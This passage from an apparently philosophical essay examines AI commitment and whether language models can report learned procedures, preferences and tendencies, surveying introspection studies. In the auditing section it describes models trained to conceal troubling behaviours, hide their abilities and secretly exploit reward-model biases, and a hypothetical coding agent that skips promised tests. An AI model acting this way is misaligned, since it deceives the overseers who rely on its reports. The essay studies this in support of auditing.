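Sellars had to explain how anyone could join such a game. If children could learn a language only by following its rules, they would already have to understand the rules, which leads to a regress much like Ryle's. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he suggested that behaviour can follow a pattern because of rules that the learner doesn't yet know. Adults who know the rules can train a child to speak as the rules require, and the child can learn to state them later.

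Brandom thinks some words exist mainly to let people say what they were already doing. People who see rain and conclude that the streets will be wet are making an inference, whether or not they can describe it. With the word "if", they can turn the inference into a claim, "if it rains, the streets get wet", which others can dispute. Brandom treats practical reasoning the same way. A woman may go straight from the thought that only her umbrella will keep her dry to opening it. Davidson would say a desire to stay dry must be part of her reason. For Brandom, "I want to stay dry" makes explicit a pattern of reasoning she already accepted in practice, rather than supplying a missing premise.

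Putting a practical ability into words, as when a cyclist tries to say how she rides, gives know-how a place in reason-giving. Sarkar uses Brandom's word "explication" for this. A player who has always blocked threats might say, "If a counter is one step from my home row, I should block it." She could already play well, but once she has said this, someone can object that she shouldn't block when she can win first, and if she agrees, she can change how she plays. This seems a better argument for being able to explain a skill than Annas's claim that people who can't explain what they do lack skill.

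People can also describe their own practice wrongly. Catchers who say that they judge a ball by the highest point of its flight have made a claim that others can challenge, but they haven't made explicit what they do. Brandom doesn't think that every reliable response is an unstated inference, either. He would probably group a small network that blocks threats with the parrot, in which case "block threats" would be our description of its play and not a principle that it accepts.

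Sarkar is more hopeful about trained agents, and compares the consequences of a commitment with a reinforcement learner's policy and the states its actions lead to. An important difference is that people often fail to do what they have committed to doing, whereas an agent can't fail to follow its policy, because its policy is whatever it would do in each situation.

### Has the agent broken its word?

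Suppose a coding agent says it will run the tests before changing a file because other people rely on that file, but then changes the file without running them. It may have broken a commitment, or it may never have made one. Fleig-Goldstein explains that the difference matters because an agent that violates a norm it is committed to is open to blame, while a system without the commitment is merely incompetent. A system can also comply without being committed, in which case it deserves no praise, so good behaviour doesn't settle whether a system has a commitment either.

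Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a commitment to do something isn't a disposition to do it. People can be committed to doing more about climate change while knowing that they do too little, but they have to be prepared to criticise themselves or accept criticism when they fail, and to try to do better. A tendency to develop a disposition isn't a commitment either, since someone who could easily become addicted to social media isn't committed to using it just because of that tendency.

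In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models never commit themselves to anything. He thinks commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to treat one's actions as one's own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives the wrong reading is malfunctioning rather than making a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They compute a probability for each possible next token and sample one, which makes their output vary but doesn't make any of it a choice. For example, a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

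Keshet accepts that free will might require only responsiveness to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza hold. But he denies that models have even this, because statistical correlations govern what they do. This isn't convincing, because a network could respond to reasons by means of correlations it has learned, just as a brain does by means of neurons. Keshet also says that training doesn't use sampling, which is true of pre-training but not of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, where the model learned from attempts it had sampled itself. The example about promises is stronger, although lawyers and debaters also argue for both sides. But we expect a lawyer to be able to say afterwards which side she believes, and to stick to her answer.

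In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) draws on Brandom to reach a similar conclusion, arguing that only the person keeps score in a conversation with a language model. People decide whether the output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it. The output may be wrong, but the model has made no commitment that would make the error its own mistake. On this view, the coding agent had no commitment to break, and neither would a more capable model. To be committed, you must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you suffer the consequences if they stop accepting what you say. Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could show that a model has such a place, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

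This fits many cases well. If a travel company's agent promises a customer a refund, she will expect the company to pay. But people already treat agents as participants to some extent. They challenge a coding agent's claim, the agent defends or withdraws it, and they may trust the agent less with the next task. Fenoglio could reply that the agent doesn't suffer from losing their trust. If that is his main objection, he and his opponents disagree about whether the agent has anything at stake, not about whether it can answer a challenge.

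Sekatskaya's view is more compatible with commitment. She calls current reasoning models emergent agents, and thinks full agency would also require lasting memory and a stable character. But she holds that within one conversation a model already carries beliefs and intentions from one step to the next. If so, a commitment might last as long as the conversation. If the coding agent changes the file in the same conversation, it could still notice the conflict with what it said about the tests, but in a new session it may have no record of what it said.

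Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. They think that current AI agents lack a unified self, and that chatbots only simulate traits such as supportiveness. But corporations don't have a unified psyche either, and we still hold them to norms by fining them or breaking them up. Chai and Railton think a corporation can be held to norms because it can pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and respond to incentives, and that this is enough. They suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable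 in a similar way.

This is a good reply to Keshet, because nobody thinks that a company must have private mental states before a contract can bind it. One could object that the company's employees understand the contract, whereas there may be nobody inside an AI agent who does. The comparison is less helpful against Fenoglio, because a company has money to lose and directors who have to answer for it, but an AI agent has neither unless people provide them. Chai and Railton acknowledge that existing laws weren't written with such agents in mind.

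Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a committed agent can keep doing as well as possible when its own limits change, by switching to a more suitable strategy. If the coding agent no longer had enough memory to run all the tests, for instance, it would run the most important ones. This capacity is useful evidence of commitment, but his claim that it is sufficient seems too generous. A chess program might search fewer moves when it has less memory, and we wouldn't say that it had committed itself to winning.

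Bilgrami's conditions suggest a further check, telling the coding agent that it skipped the tests. An apology would be weak evidence of a commitment, since models can learn to please people by agreeing with them. It would be stronger evidence if the agent ran the tests, repaired any damage, and ran them before the next change without a reminder. The check should also include accusing the agent of skipping tests that it did run. If it corrects the real mistake and rejects the false accusation, it makes sense to say that it broke a commitment, at least within that session. If it apologises for both and then skips the tests again, Keshet's description fits it better.

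## Can a model trained to do a task say how it does it?

An agent can defend its explanation of a move against every challenge even when the explanation is wrong. Researchers can test for this by training a model on a task whose solution they know and then asking the model how it does the task.

Emil Ryd and colleagues (2026), in the forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, describe the most direct test of this kind. They trained two fairly small language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks. (The numbers in the names give the models' approximate sizes in billions of weights.)

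### Four tasks with known solutions

The easiest task was sorting four to eight whole numbers in increasing order. The hardest was chess, where the model had to give the first move of the solution to a puzzle position. Both models' pre-training data presumably included sorting and chess, so Ryd and colleagues also made up two new tasks.

In the lookup task, each example comes with two tables. The first gives numbers for Greek letters, and the second gives colours for numbers. The model receives two letters and has to answer with a colour. Suppose that these are the tables:

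| Letter | Its number | Number | Its colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 5 | 4 | red |
| β | 14 | 9 | green |
| γ | 9 | 19 | yellow |

If the letters are α and β, the correct answer is green:

1. Look up the letters: α is 5 and β is 14.
2. Subtract the smaller number from the larger: 14 − 5 = 9.
3. Look up the result: 9 is green.

Step 2 isn't in the instructions, so the model has to discover it from examples of correct answers. Adding the numbers would give 19 and the wrong color, yellow. Every example has new random tables, so the model can't just remember that α and β go with green. If it still answers correctly with tables it has never seen, it almost certainly works out the difference in some way, and an explanation that doesn't mention subtraction leaves out the key step.

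The other new task was a game called Hot Square Capture. Two players have one piece each on a four-by-four board. A piece moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and a player wins by capturing the other's piece. Half the squares are "hot", in a chequerboard pattern, and a piece can capture only when it moves off a hot square. Every such move ends on an ordinary square, so a piece on a hot square is always safe. Someone who understood the game could give this as a reason for a move. Ryd and colleagues calculated the best moves for all 480 positions (16 × 15 ways to place the two pieces, with either player to move).

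In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the models to answer in a single forward pass. They then asked each model to justify individual answers straight after giving them and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules of the task. They left out the rules question for chess. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the explanations with access to the rules.

### Better play without better explanations

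Both models improved at all four tasks, but their explanations of the grid game and of chess did not improve to match. They typically made up reasons that were false under the rules. In one explanation of the grid game, a move's validity depended on whether the square between the two pieces was hot. Hot squares matter only for captures, and a piece captures on the next square, so no square lies between the two pieces. In chess, Llama made up reasons that were only partly intelligible, and what gpt-oss-20b wrote about the game became less intelligible as its training went on. Ryd and colleagues conclude that models trained to answer in a single pass can't give a correct reason for what they do, with sorting as a partial exception.

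Even the success with sorting may not mean much, because the model can already see the sorted list when it justifies its answer, and the rule is obvious from the list. Increasing order is also what most people would guess first. Ryd and colleagues saw how well guessing can work in a version of the lookup task where the model had to add the two numbers. The trained model often stated the rule correctly, but they later realised that it had guessed the rule about as often before training.

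A model that had sorted numbers sometimes said that it arranged them by length and then alphabetically. This was considered a bad explanation, but the method gives exactly the right order for whole numbers written in the usual way. For example, 7 comes before 12 because it is shorter, and 12 comes before 31 because 1 comes before 3. We therefore can't tell from the sorted numbers whether the model compared sizes or strings of digits. This is a problem for any test that marks an explanation by comparing it with the rule the researchers had in mind.

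Ryd and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better if it reasons in writing while it learns. They trained Llama and gpt-oss-20b on the grid game, using reinforcement learning much like DeepSeek's, and let the models write whatever they liked before each move. Both learned the task, but neither learned to state the rules or give correct reasons for its moves. Before training, both correctly said that they didn't know the rules. After training, Llama stated incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them.

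This surprised the researchers, but one commenter on the post thought it was predictable, because writing "I know the rules" would not have earned the model any more reward. The commenter had argued in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that much of what models write before answering is left over from training and isn't used to reach the answer. If that happened here, the models learned to play without relying on their written reasoning.

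### Were these skills in the first place?

Ryd and colleagues point out that their models learned the tasks very narrowly. For example, models trained to sort did notably worse when they had to insert a new number into an already sorted list. Such a model seems to have learned something closer to a habit than a skill, and it may have no general rule to report. A similar worry applies to the grid game, where 86% of positions are draws with best play, so a model may often do well just by avoiding blunders. The lookup task is a better test of skill because the model must handle new tables every time.

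Training also damaged the models' ability to answer questions. Ryd and colleagues mixed in ordinary question-and-answer examples to prevent this, but after long training on chess, a model still tended to answer any question about chess with a move. Without the extra examples, it completely lost the ability to justify its moves. A bad explanation from such a model may show only that it can no longer talk about chess.

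It is also hard to tell whether a model has correctly explained its chess move. A judge will naturally look for reasons that a chess player would accept, such as that the move attacks two pieces at once. But the model could have found the move in some other way, and then this explanation would be false even if it gave a good reason for the move. Ryd and colleagues accept that they could be wrong about what happens inside their models, though they chose tasks that make this unlikely. For the lookup task, at least, it is hard to see how a model could get the answer without doing the subtraction.

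Another commenter suspected that larger models, or models trained to reason, would do much better. Ryd and colleagues agreed that someone should test more models, but pointed out that gpt-oss-20b is a recent reasoning model. The commenter then found the results more surprising.

An earlier experiment had a similar result with a much larger but older model. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to classify short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". To make sure it had learned the intended rule and not a similar one, they included awkward cases, such as misspellings and changes of word order. The model was right more than 90% of the time on all ten rules they examined. But when they asked it to state the rules in its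 own words, it answered none of the 200 questions correctly, even though each came with labelled examples that would have helped a person work out the rule.

Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly stated 72% of the rules from examples in its input, compared with 7% for the original GPT-3. But GPT-4 could have worked out the rules from the examples, as an outsider would, so its success doesn't show that it could report a rule it had learned in training.

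Even when a model's explanations fail in these ways, they may still be connected to whatever produced its answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that something can influence an explanation without being mentioned in it.

### Naming a tendency

Models have done much better when asked about a general tendency. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them. For instance, they trained some models to choose risky options and others to choose safe ones, and the models could report which they preferred. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from this work, in which a model trained on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure.

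Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with models that anyone can download. They trained a model with 9 billion weights to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain reward. The model then described itself correctly every time they asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. They also trained a model with 32 billion weights to write insecure code, and it reported this in 82% of its answers.

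In their third experiment, Bozoukov and colleagues used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word without using the word itself or revealing its aim. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to steer conversations towards "ring" or "spring", then asked which word it wanted the user to say. About 70% of its answers fitted the word it had been pursuing. These questions were about the model's aim, not how it steered the conversation, and people are also better at reporting what they are trying to do than how they do it.

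A model's description of itself can change when its behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which is known to make models behave badly in other ways too. The resulting models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself. After further training corrected their behaviour, they rated themselves as less harmful again.

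There may be a simple reason why models can report tendencies like these. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments fine-tuning essentially adds the same vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity whatever the input. This vector pushes the model towards a general concept. If the concept is risk, the same vector could make the model choose a gamble and call itself a risk-taker. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost all of their models' self-descriptions by adding a single vector. But a vector from the gambling experiment did little to make a model report that it writes insecure code, and a vector from the insecure-code experiment did little to make a model report that it takes risks. These models therefore don't seem to have relied on a general ability to examine themselves.

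On this explanation, the same training produced both the model's skill and its report of that skill, so the report is not accurate by luck. But the model could give it without having discovered anything about itself. Similarly, a person who picked up a northern accent and the habit of calling herself a northerner from the same friends would describe herself accurately, even if she had never noticed her accent.

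Models do much worse with tendencies that nobody has recently trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how they would behave in nine existing tests. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, across many school and university subjects. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do this in any subject.

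Across all the tests, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was just .04. It rose to .24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of .28. The models' reports about themselves are no more accurate than an outsider's guess, so they fail the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering.

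Blandfort and Pawar asked a harder question than Betley and colleagues did. A model can accurately report that it tends to give in to pressure without being able to report whether it gives in more often about law than about chemistry. Blandfort and Pawar's result therefore suggests that the earlier findings apply mainly to strong, uniform, newly trained tendencies, but it doesn't refute them.

### Reporting a weighting

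A learned preference can be more complicated than a taste for risk. Someone choosing a flat may care about its size, light and ceiling height, but not equally. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they have learned to give each feature of a choice.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made a different kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five features, and a random number between −100 and +100 fixed how much the character cared about each. The character chose the option with the higher score, where

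score = the sum, over the features, of weight × value

and the values are on a common scale, which we can take to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that only two features matter, and that Macbeth gives floor area a weight of +30 and ceiling height a weight of −70. One flat has an area of 0.8 and a ceiling height of 0.9, so it scores 24 − 63 = −39. Another has an area of 0.4 and a height of 0.2, so it scores 12 − 14 = −2. Macbeth takes the second flat, although it is smaller and has lower ceilings.

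Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data never stated how heavily the characters weighed each feature. The researchers then had the models make new choices, and used these to estimate the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models made no actual choices in these conversations, so they had none to look back on and infer the weights from. They also couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, which gives no reason to think, for example, that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings.

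In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. They measured the largest, which has 32 billion weights, at two points in its training.

| Model | Correlation between its choices and the intended weights | Correlation between its reports and its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .84 | .54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .87 | .50 |
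| Qwen3 32B, earlier in training | .82 | .25 |
| Qwen3 32B, later in training | .92 | .83 |

Plunkett and colleagues also asked their two models to report their weights before this training. Those reports barely correlated with the trained models' choices (.10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini), so background knowledge can't explain the results in the table. A correlation of .54 still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a user who relied on such a report would sometimes be badly misled about a particular feature. People's reports are imperfect too, and the best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues cite is about .80.

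The models may have produced their answers without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues say that a side effect of the training could have been to dispose the models to report the right weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who doubt most claims that models can introspect, credit the experiment with strong controls in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), but note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. This distinction matters for whether the models have self-knowledge, but less to someone who only wants to know what the models' choices depend on.

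The two rows for Qwen3 show that skill can develop before the ability to explain it. At the earlier point, the model already chose well, but anyone who stopped there would have concluded that it couldn't explain its choices. More training of the same kind improved its choices a little and its reports greatly, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports stayed poor, and those of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions tended to be the opposite of the truth.

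Atkinson and colleagues think the reason is where a model stores what it has learned. When they removed the effects of training from one group of layers at a time, they found that the later version of the 32-billion-weight model relied on layers five or six places earlier than the less accurate version did. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in early enough layers that the machinery it already has for putting things into words can use it.

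To test this idea, they took the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preference weights, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. So where training put the preferences had affected how well the model could describe them, and its size alone did not explain the earlier failure.

### Is there a boundary between tendencies and procedures?

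Models may be able to report what they are inclined to do but not how they do it. A commenter on Ryd and colleagues' post suggested a possible reason. A chatbot has learned to write in the character of an assistant, and it has read about many kinds of people. If it is trained to choose gambles, it can make this part of the character, because people who like risk are a familiar type. But no familiar type of person turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them. The model may therefore learn the subtraction as a reflex, and the assistant character would get the colours right without being aware of the subtraction.

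This fits the vector explanation fairly well, since on both accounts a model can report what it has learned if training pushes it towards a concept it already has. But this doesn't explain everything. "I subtract the numbers" is easy to say, and the model certainly has the concept of subtraction. No familiar kind of person gives ceiling height a weight of −70, yet GPT-4o could report such weights with some accuracy.

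The models also differ between the experiments. Ryd and colleagues used models with about 8 and 20 billion parameters. Atkinson and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3 models couldn't even report preference weights after ordinary training, so the models that failed to explain the grid game might have failed at that too. Comparing their explanations of the game with GPT-4o's reports about flats therefore wouldn't be a fair test of whether procedures are harder to report than preferences.

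Model size can't fully explain which models can describe how they do a task, though. Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, one described its taste for risk correctly every time, another gave worse than useless reports of the weights it gave different factors, and a third couldn't explain a simple board game. The models came from three different developers, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a single strong tendency is easier to report than a set of weights, and that a small model may be able to report only the tendency.

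The best evidence against a strict boundary comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which reports experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number or dividing it by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a meaningless name, and the training data never included its definition. When asked what a function did, the model could correctly define most of the simpler ones, but it struggled with some more complicated ones. It also did well with unusual functions, such as adding 883.

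To account for lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about a different function. GPT-3.5 passed this comparison, which the addition version of the lookup task had failed. So a model can learn a rule purely from examples and then state it.

A definition such as "add 14" describes the model's output, not how the model produces it, and would be just as true if the model had memorised every answer. The rules of the grid game likewise describe which moves are possible, not how the model finds a good one, yet Ryd and colleagues' models couldn't state them. If there is a boundary between what models can and can't state, it isn't the one between tendencies and rules.

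The functions had an advantage over the grid game because they are short and have standard definitions, which must have appeared many times in pre-training. Their names may also have helped the model connect everything it learned about each function. When the researchers left out the names and trained models on a mixture of two functions, the models almost always produced the right outputs but were poor at identifying the two functions, though better than chance. However, a name isn't enough on its own, because Hot Square Capture also has one.

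Models can often report what they have learned if a familiar word or formula sums it up, and they do worse as the answer gets longer or less familiar. The evidence fits this gradual decline better than a sharp boundary between what models can and can't report. Model size, training method and length of training also matter. On this view, an agent that had learned to favor corners in the board game would be more likely to say so than to describe correctly how it weighs a threat against a chance to win.

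Nobody seems to have tested whether models report their attitudes better than their procedures when everything else is held fixed. Researchers could train copies of one large model to do different things with the numbers in the lookup task, with some subtracting them, some adding them and some picking the larger. They could also train each copy to prefer either risk or safety, then ask every copy about both its procedure and its preference. Comparing the copies would show how much of their success was guessing. If they could name their attitude to risk but not their arithmetic, even after long and varied training, the case that models have special difficulty with procedures would be much stronger.

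## Can models be trained to report what they have learned, and is that self-knowledge?

Models that haven't been trained to report what they have learned do so unreliably. Singh and colleagues describe how Plunkett and colleagues took the models that had learned to choose flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor, trained them on examples of accurate reports, and then asked about kinds of choice that the examples hadn't covered. The correlation between reports and choices rose from about .5 to about .75 for both models. Reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models improved about as much.

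This kind of training requires someone who already knows the right answers. It would be more useful if a model could learn from behaviours developers know about and then report ones they don't.

### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to achieve this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without changing the weights it already has. Their method has five steps:

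1. They make many copies of one model and give each copy a behaviour of their choosing. To get a copy that plays down car safety problems, for example, they instruct the original model to act that way, collect its replies, and train the copy on them.
2. They write general questions, such as whether the copy does anything unusual, and pair them with the correct answer for each copy. If a copy adds mistakes when someone asks it to fix their spelling, the correct answer is that it does this.
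3. They attach the same adapter to every copy and adjust only the adapter, until each copy gives its own answer.
4. They question some copies that they kept out of step 3, have another model score the reports for accuracy, and train the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
5. They attach the finished adapter to a new model derived from the same original, and ask it what it has learned.

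The third step is the important one because every copy gets the same adapter and the same kind of question, so differences in their answers can only come from what they have learned. The researchers made nearly 700 copies, mostly from a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models. Their makers gave each model one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined the models' internal activity.

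The 59% is the investigator's success rate, and the investigator could use ordinary conversation with the model to follow up on anything the adapter brought out. Of the 56 models, 50 gave at least one correct report themselves. That is impressive for models trained not to confess, but one correct report is an easy standard to meet if a model also gives many wrong ones.

Larger models benefited more from an adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. The tested behaviours were new to the adapter but of the same kinds as those in its training. Reports were much less accurate for behaviours that differed more from the training ones. Training the 14-billion-weight model's adapter on five kinds of behaviour instead of one raised the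 share of correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, and adding more kinds didn't help.

The adapter also produces many false positives. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that lacked the behaviours from its training, the models tended to report those behaviours anyway. Hidden abilities were mentioned in 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately hid their abilities, and in 15.8% of answers from models that hid nothing. At these rates, if one model in ten hid its abilities, a single answer saying so would be right less than one time in five.

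The mix of behaviours in the training also affects how accurate the reports are. When the researchers added a hundred copies with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, correct reports of AuditBench's more sinister behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, the reports depend partly on what is likely in general, as people's explanations did in Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

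The most revealing failure involved a model with 52 habits that all served to please reward models, the programs developers often use to score outputs during training. Reward models have biases, and this model had been trained to exploit dozens of them and to keep quiet about it. In answer to 100 general questions, it reported 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that it was trying to please reward models.

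The makers had directly trained 15 of those 16 habits into the model. It had picked up the other one by generalising, which suggests that its habits had something in common. Someone who heard all 16 reports would know a good deal about what the model did, but would still have to work out why. The adapter's training may partly explain this failure, because each copy had only one behaviour to report and the correct answers described behaviours, not aims. This doesn't show that models can't learn to report their aims, but an auditor shouldn't expect this adapter to reveal them.

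Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter brings out an ability that models already have. They found that adding a single vector at one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model more than doubled its rate of correct reports. A change that small could hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. They don't claim that the models introspect in any strict sense.

### Explanations that follow the behaviour

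Developers can also train a model to explain particular answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The explanation is easy to check by removing the hint. Before training, Qwen3 8B was completely right 8.9% of the time. It rarely predicted a change, though about half of its answers did change. After training on correct explanations, it was right 83.4% of the time.

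Training a model to report what it has learned can also change how it answers ordinary questions. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training one copy of Qwen to explain another copy, which they left unchanged. They accept that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. A user of the trained copy will want to know about that copy's answers, which may differ from those of the unchanged one.

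In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the trained copy's explanations when its answers change. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation in the training data is then that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. But by the end of training, the copy might answer B either way. It should still predict a change if it has merely learned to imitate its training data, but no change if its explanations follow its own behaviour.

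Guo and colleagues found that the trained model's explanations usually matched its new behaviour, which they call introspective coupling. When the trained model's behaviour and the original's called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fitted its own behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions. It did so 82% of the time on a task where it judged people's conduct and might flatter a user who told the story in the first person, and 63% of the time on a task about whether it would refuse a request if the user had a different role.

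The effect depended on how they trained the model. Their training tries to minimise

error in the explanations + λ × change in the model's ordinary answers

where λ (lambda) determines how heavily the training penalises changes in the answers. With λ set to 0, the answers drifted much further, and the explanations then fitted the original model better than the trained one. Even quite a small penalty was enough to reverse this.

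Guo and colleagues think that coupling arises when the training explanations are mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they kept updating the explanations to match the model's current answers but made a fixed share of them wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. However, it also appeared when they trained Qwen only on explanations of Llama's answers, even though the correct explanations for the two original models agreed just 53% of the time. Perhaps the explanations that are wrong about Qwen interfere less with coupling than random errors do because they are true of a similar model. Guo and colleagues also found some evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the speed of training, so it is probably incomplete.

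They also copied the model's internal activity from one question to another at many places in the model. The places where this changed the answer were largely the places where it changed the explanation, with a correlation of .89 between the two effects. In the model trained without the penalty, the correlation was .53. This is good evidence that the coupled model explains its answers using much of the same machinery that produces them.

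The model could also explain behaviour it had only just learned. Guo and colleagues invented multiple-choice questions full of nonsense words and trained the model to give particular answers, without training it to explain them. It explained 90.5% of these answers correctly. A model that had the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted the answers only at chance. In a more realistic test, they added training on warm, empathetic conversations, which makes models more inclined to agree with the user. The model's explanations shifted along with its answers.

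Each of these models learned to explain only one kind of influence, such as a hint or the user's role, and the questioner had to name it. They might do much worse on an open question about what affected their answer. Even so, the results show that a model can do more than repeat a description from its training.

### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues hold models to a standard similar to the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. They require privileged access, by which they mean that a report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.

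Some well-known experiments fail this test. In one by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama read short descriptions of people's actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. The researchers had labeled each description based on Llama's own internal activity, and Llama had to predict the labels for new descriptions. It did well, but it didn't need to detect its own activity to do so. The activity tracked whether the action was wrong, so Llama could succeed by judging the action. When Singh and colleagues replaced these labels with ones based on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to right and wrong, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the most common label.

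For another version of the task, they trained a simple classifier that was given only the words, before any processing by the model. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They got a similar result with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict how strongly they held a belief when the text contradicted it. If the text claimed that the capital of France was Rome, for instance, a classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models.

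Li and colleagues' experiment is stronger on this point, because they also trained Llama 3.1 8B to explain Qwen's answers from the same examples. Llama was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Qwen. Both models were given the same questions and hints, so Qwen must have had some advantage in explaining its own answers.

A model can have this advantage without examining itself. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, models had to describe what a given pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity responded to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. Qwen scored 70.3, and a much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first helped it translate the smaller model's activity into its own. Singh and colleagues argue that models have an advantage in such tasks because they already work with the kind of activity they have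 to describe. The similar scores of the two small Llamas support this, since Llama 3 8B was describing another model's activity and so wasn't introspecting.

The hint task has a different explanation. Qwen can say what it would answer without the hint by working out its answer without using the hint. Singh and colleagues make this point about an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could after similar training. Similarly, a catcher can predict which way she would run for a ball by imagining it coming towards her. She may be right more often than anyone else, but this doesn't give her any knowledge of how she uses the angle of her gaze.

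In *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), models showed a similar advantage without any special training. They had to do four tasks without writing out any reasoning:

- predict a particular word of their own reply, such as the fifth
- predict how they would resolve a moral dilemma after reasoning about it at length
- work out which of five versions of a question had produced one of their replies
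- give clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the same model then had to guess.

On average, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did with it, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .021).

The paper counts this as introspection, which it defines as accurately working out something about one's own policy without writing out the reasoning. The definition is reasonable, but a model can meet it by starting to compute its reply and reading off the fifth word. The clue-giving task adds little, since nearly every model scored above 90%.

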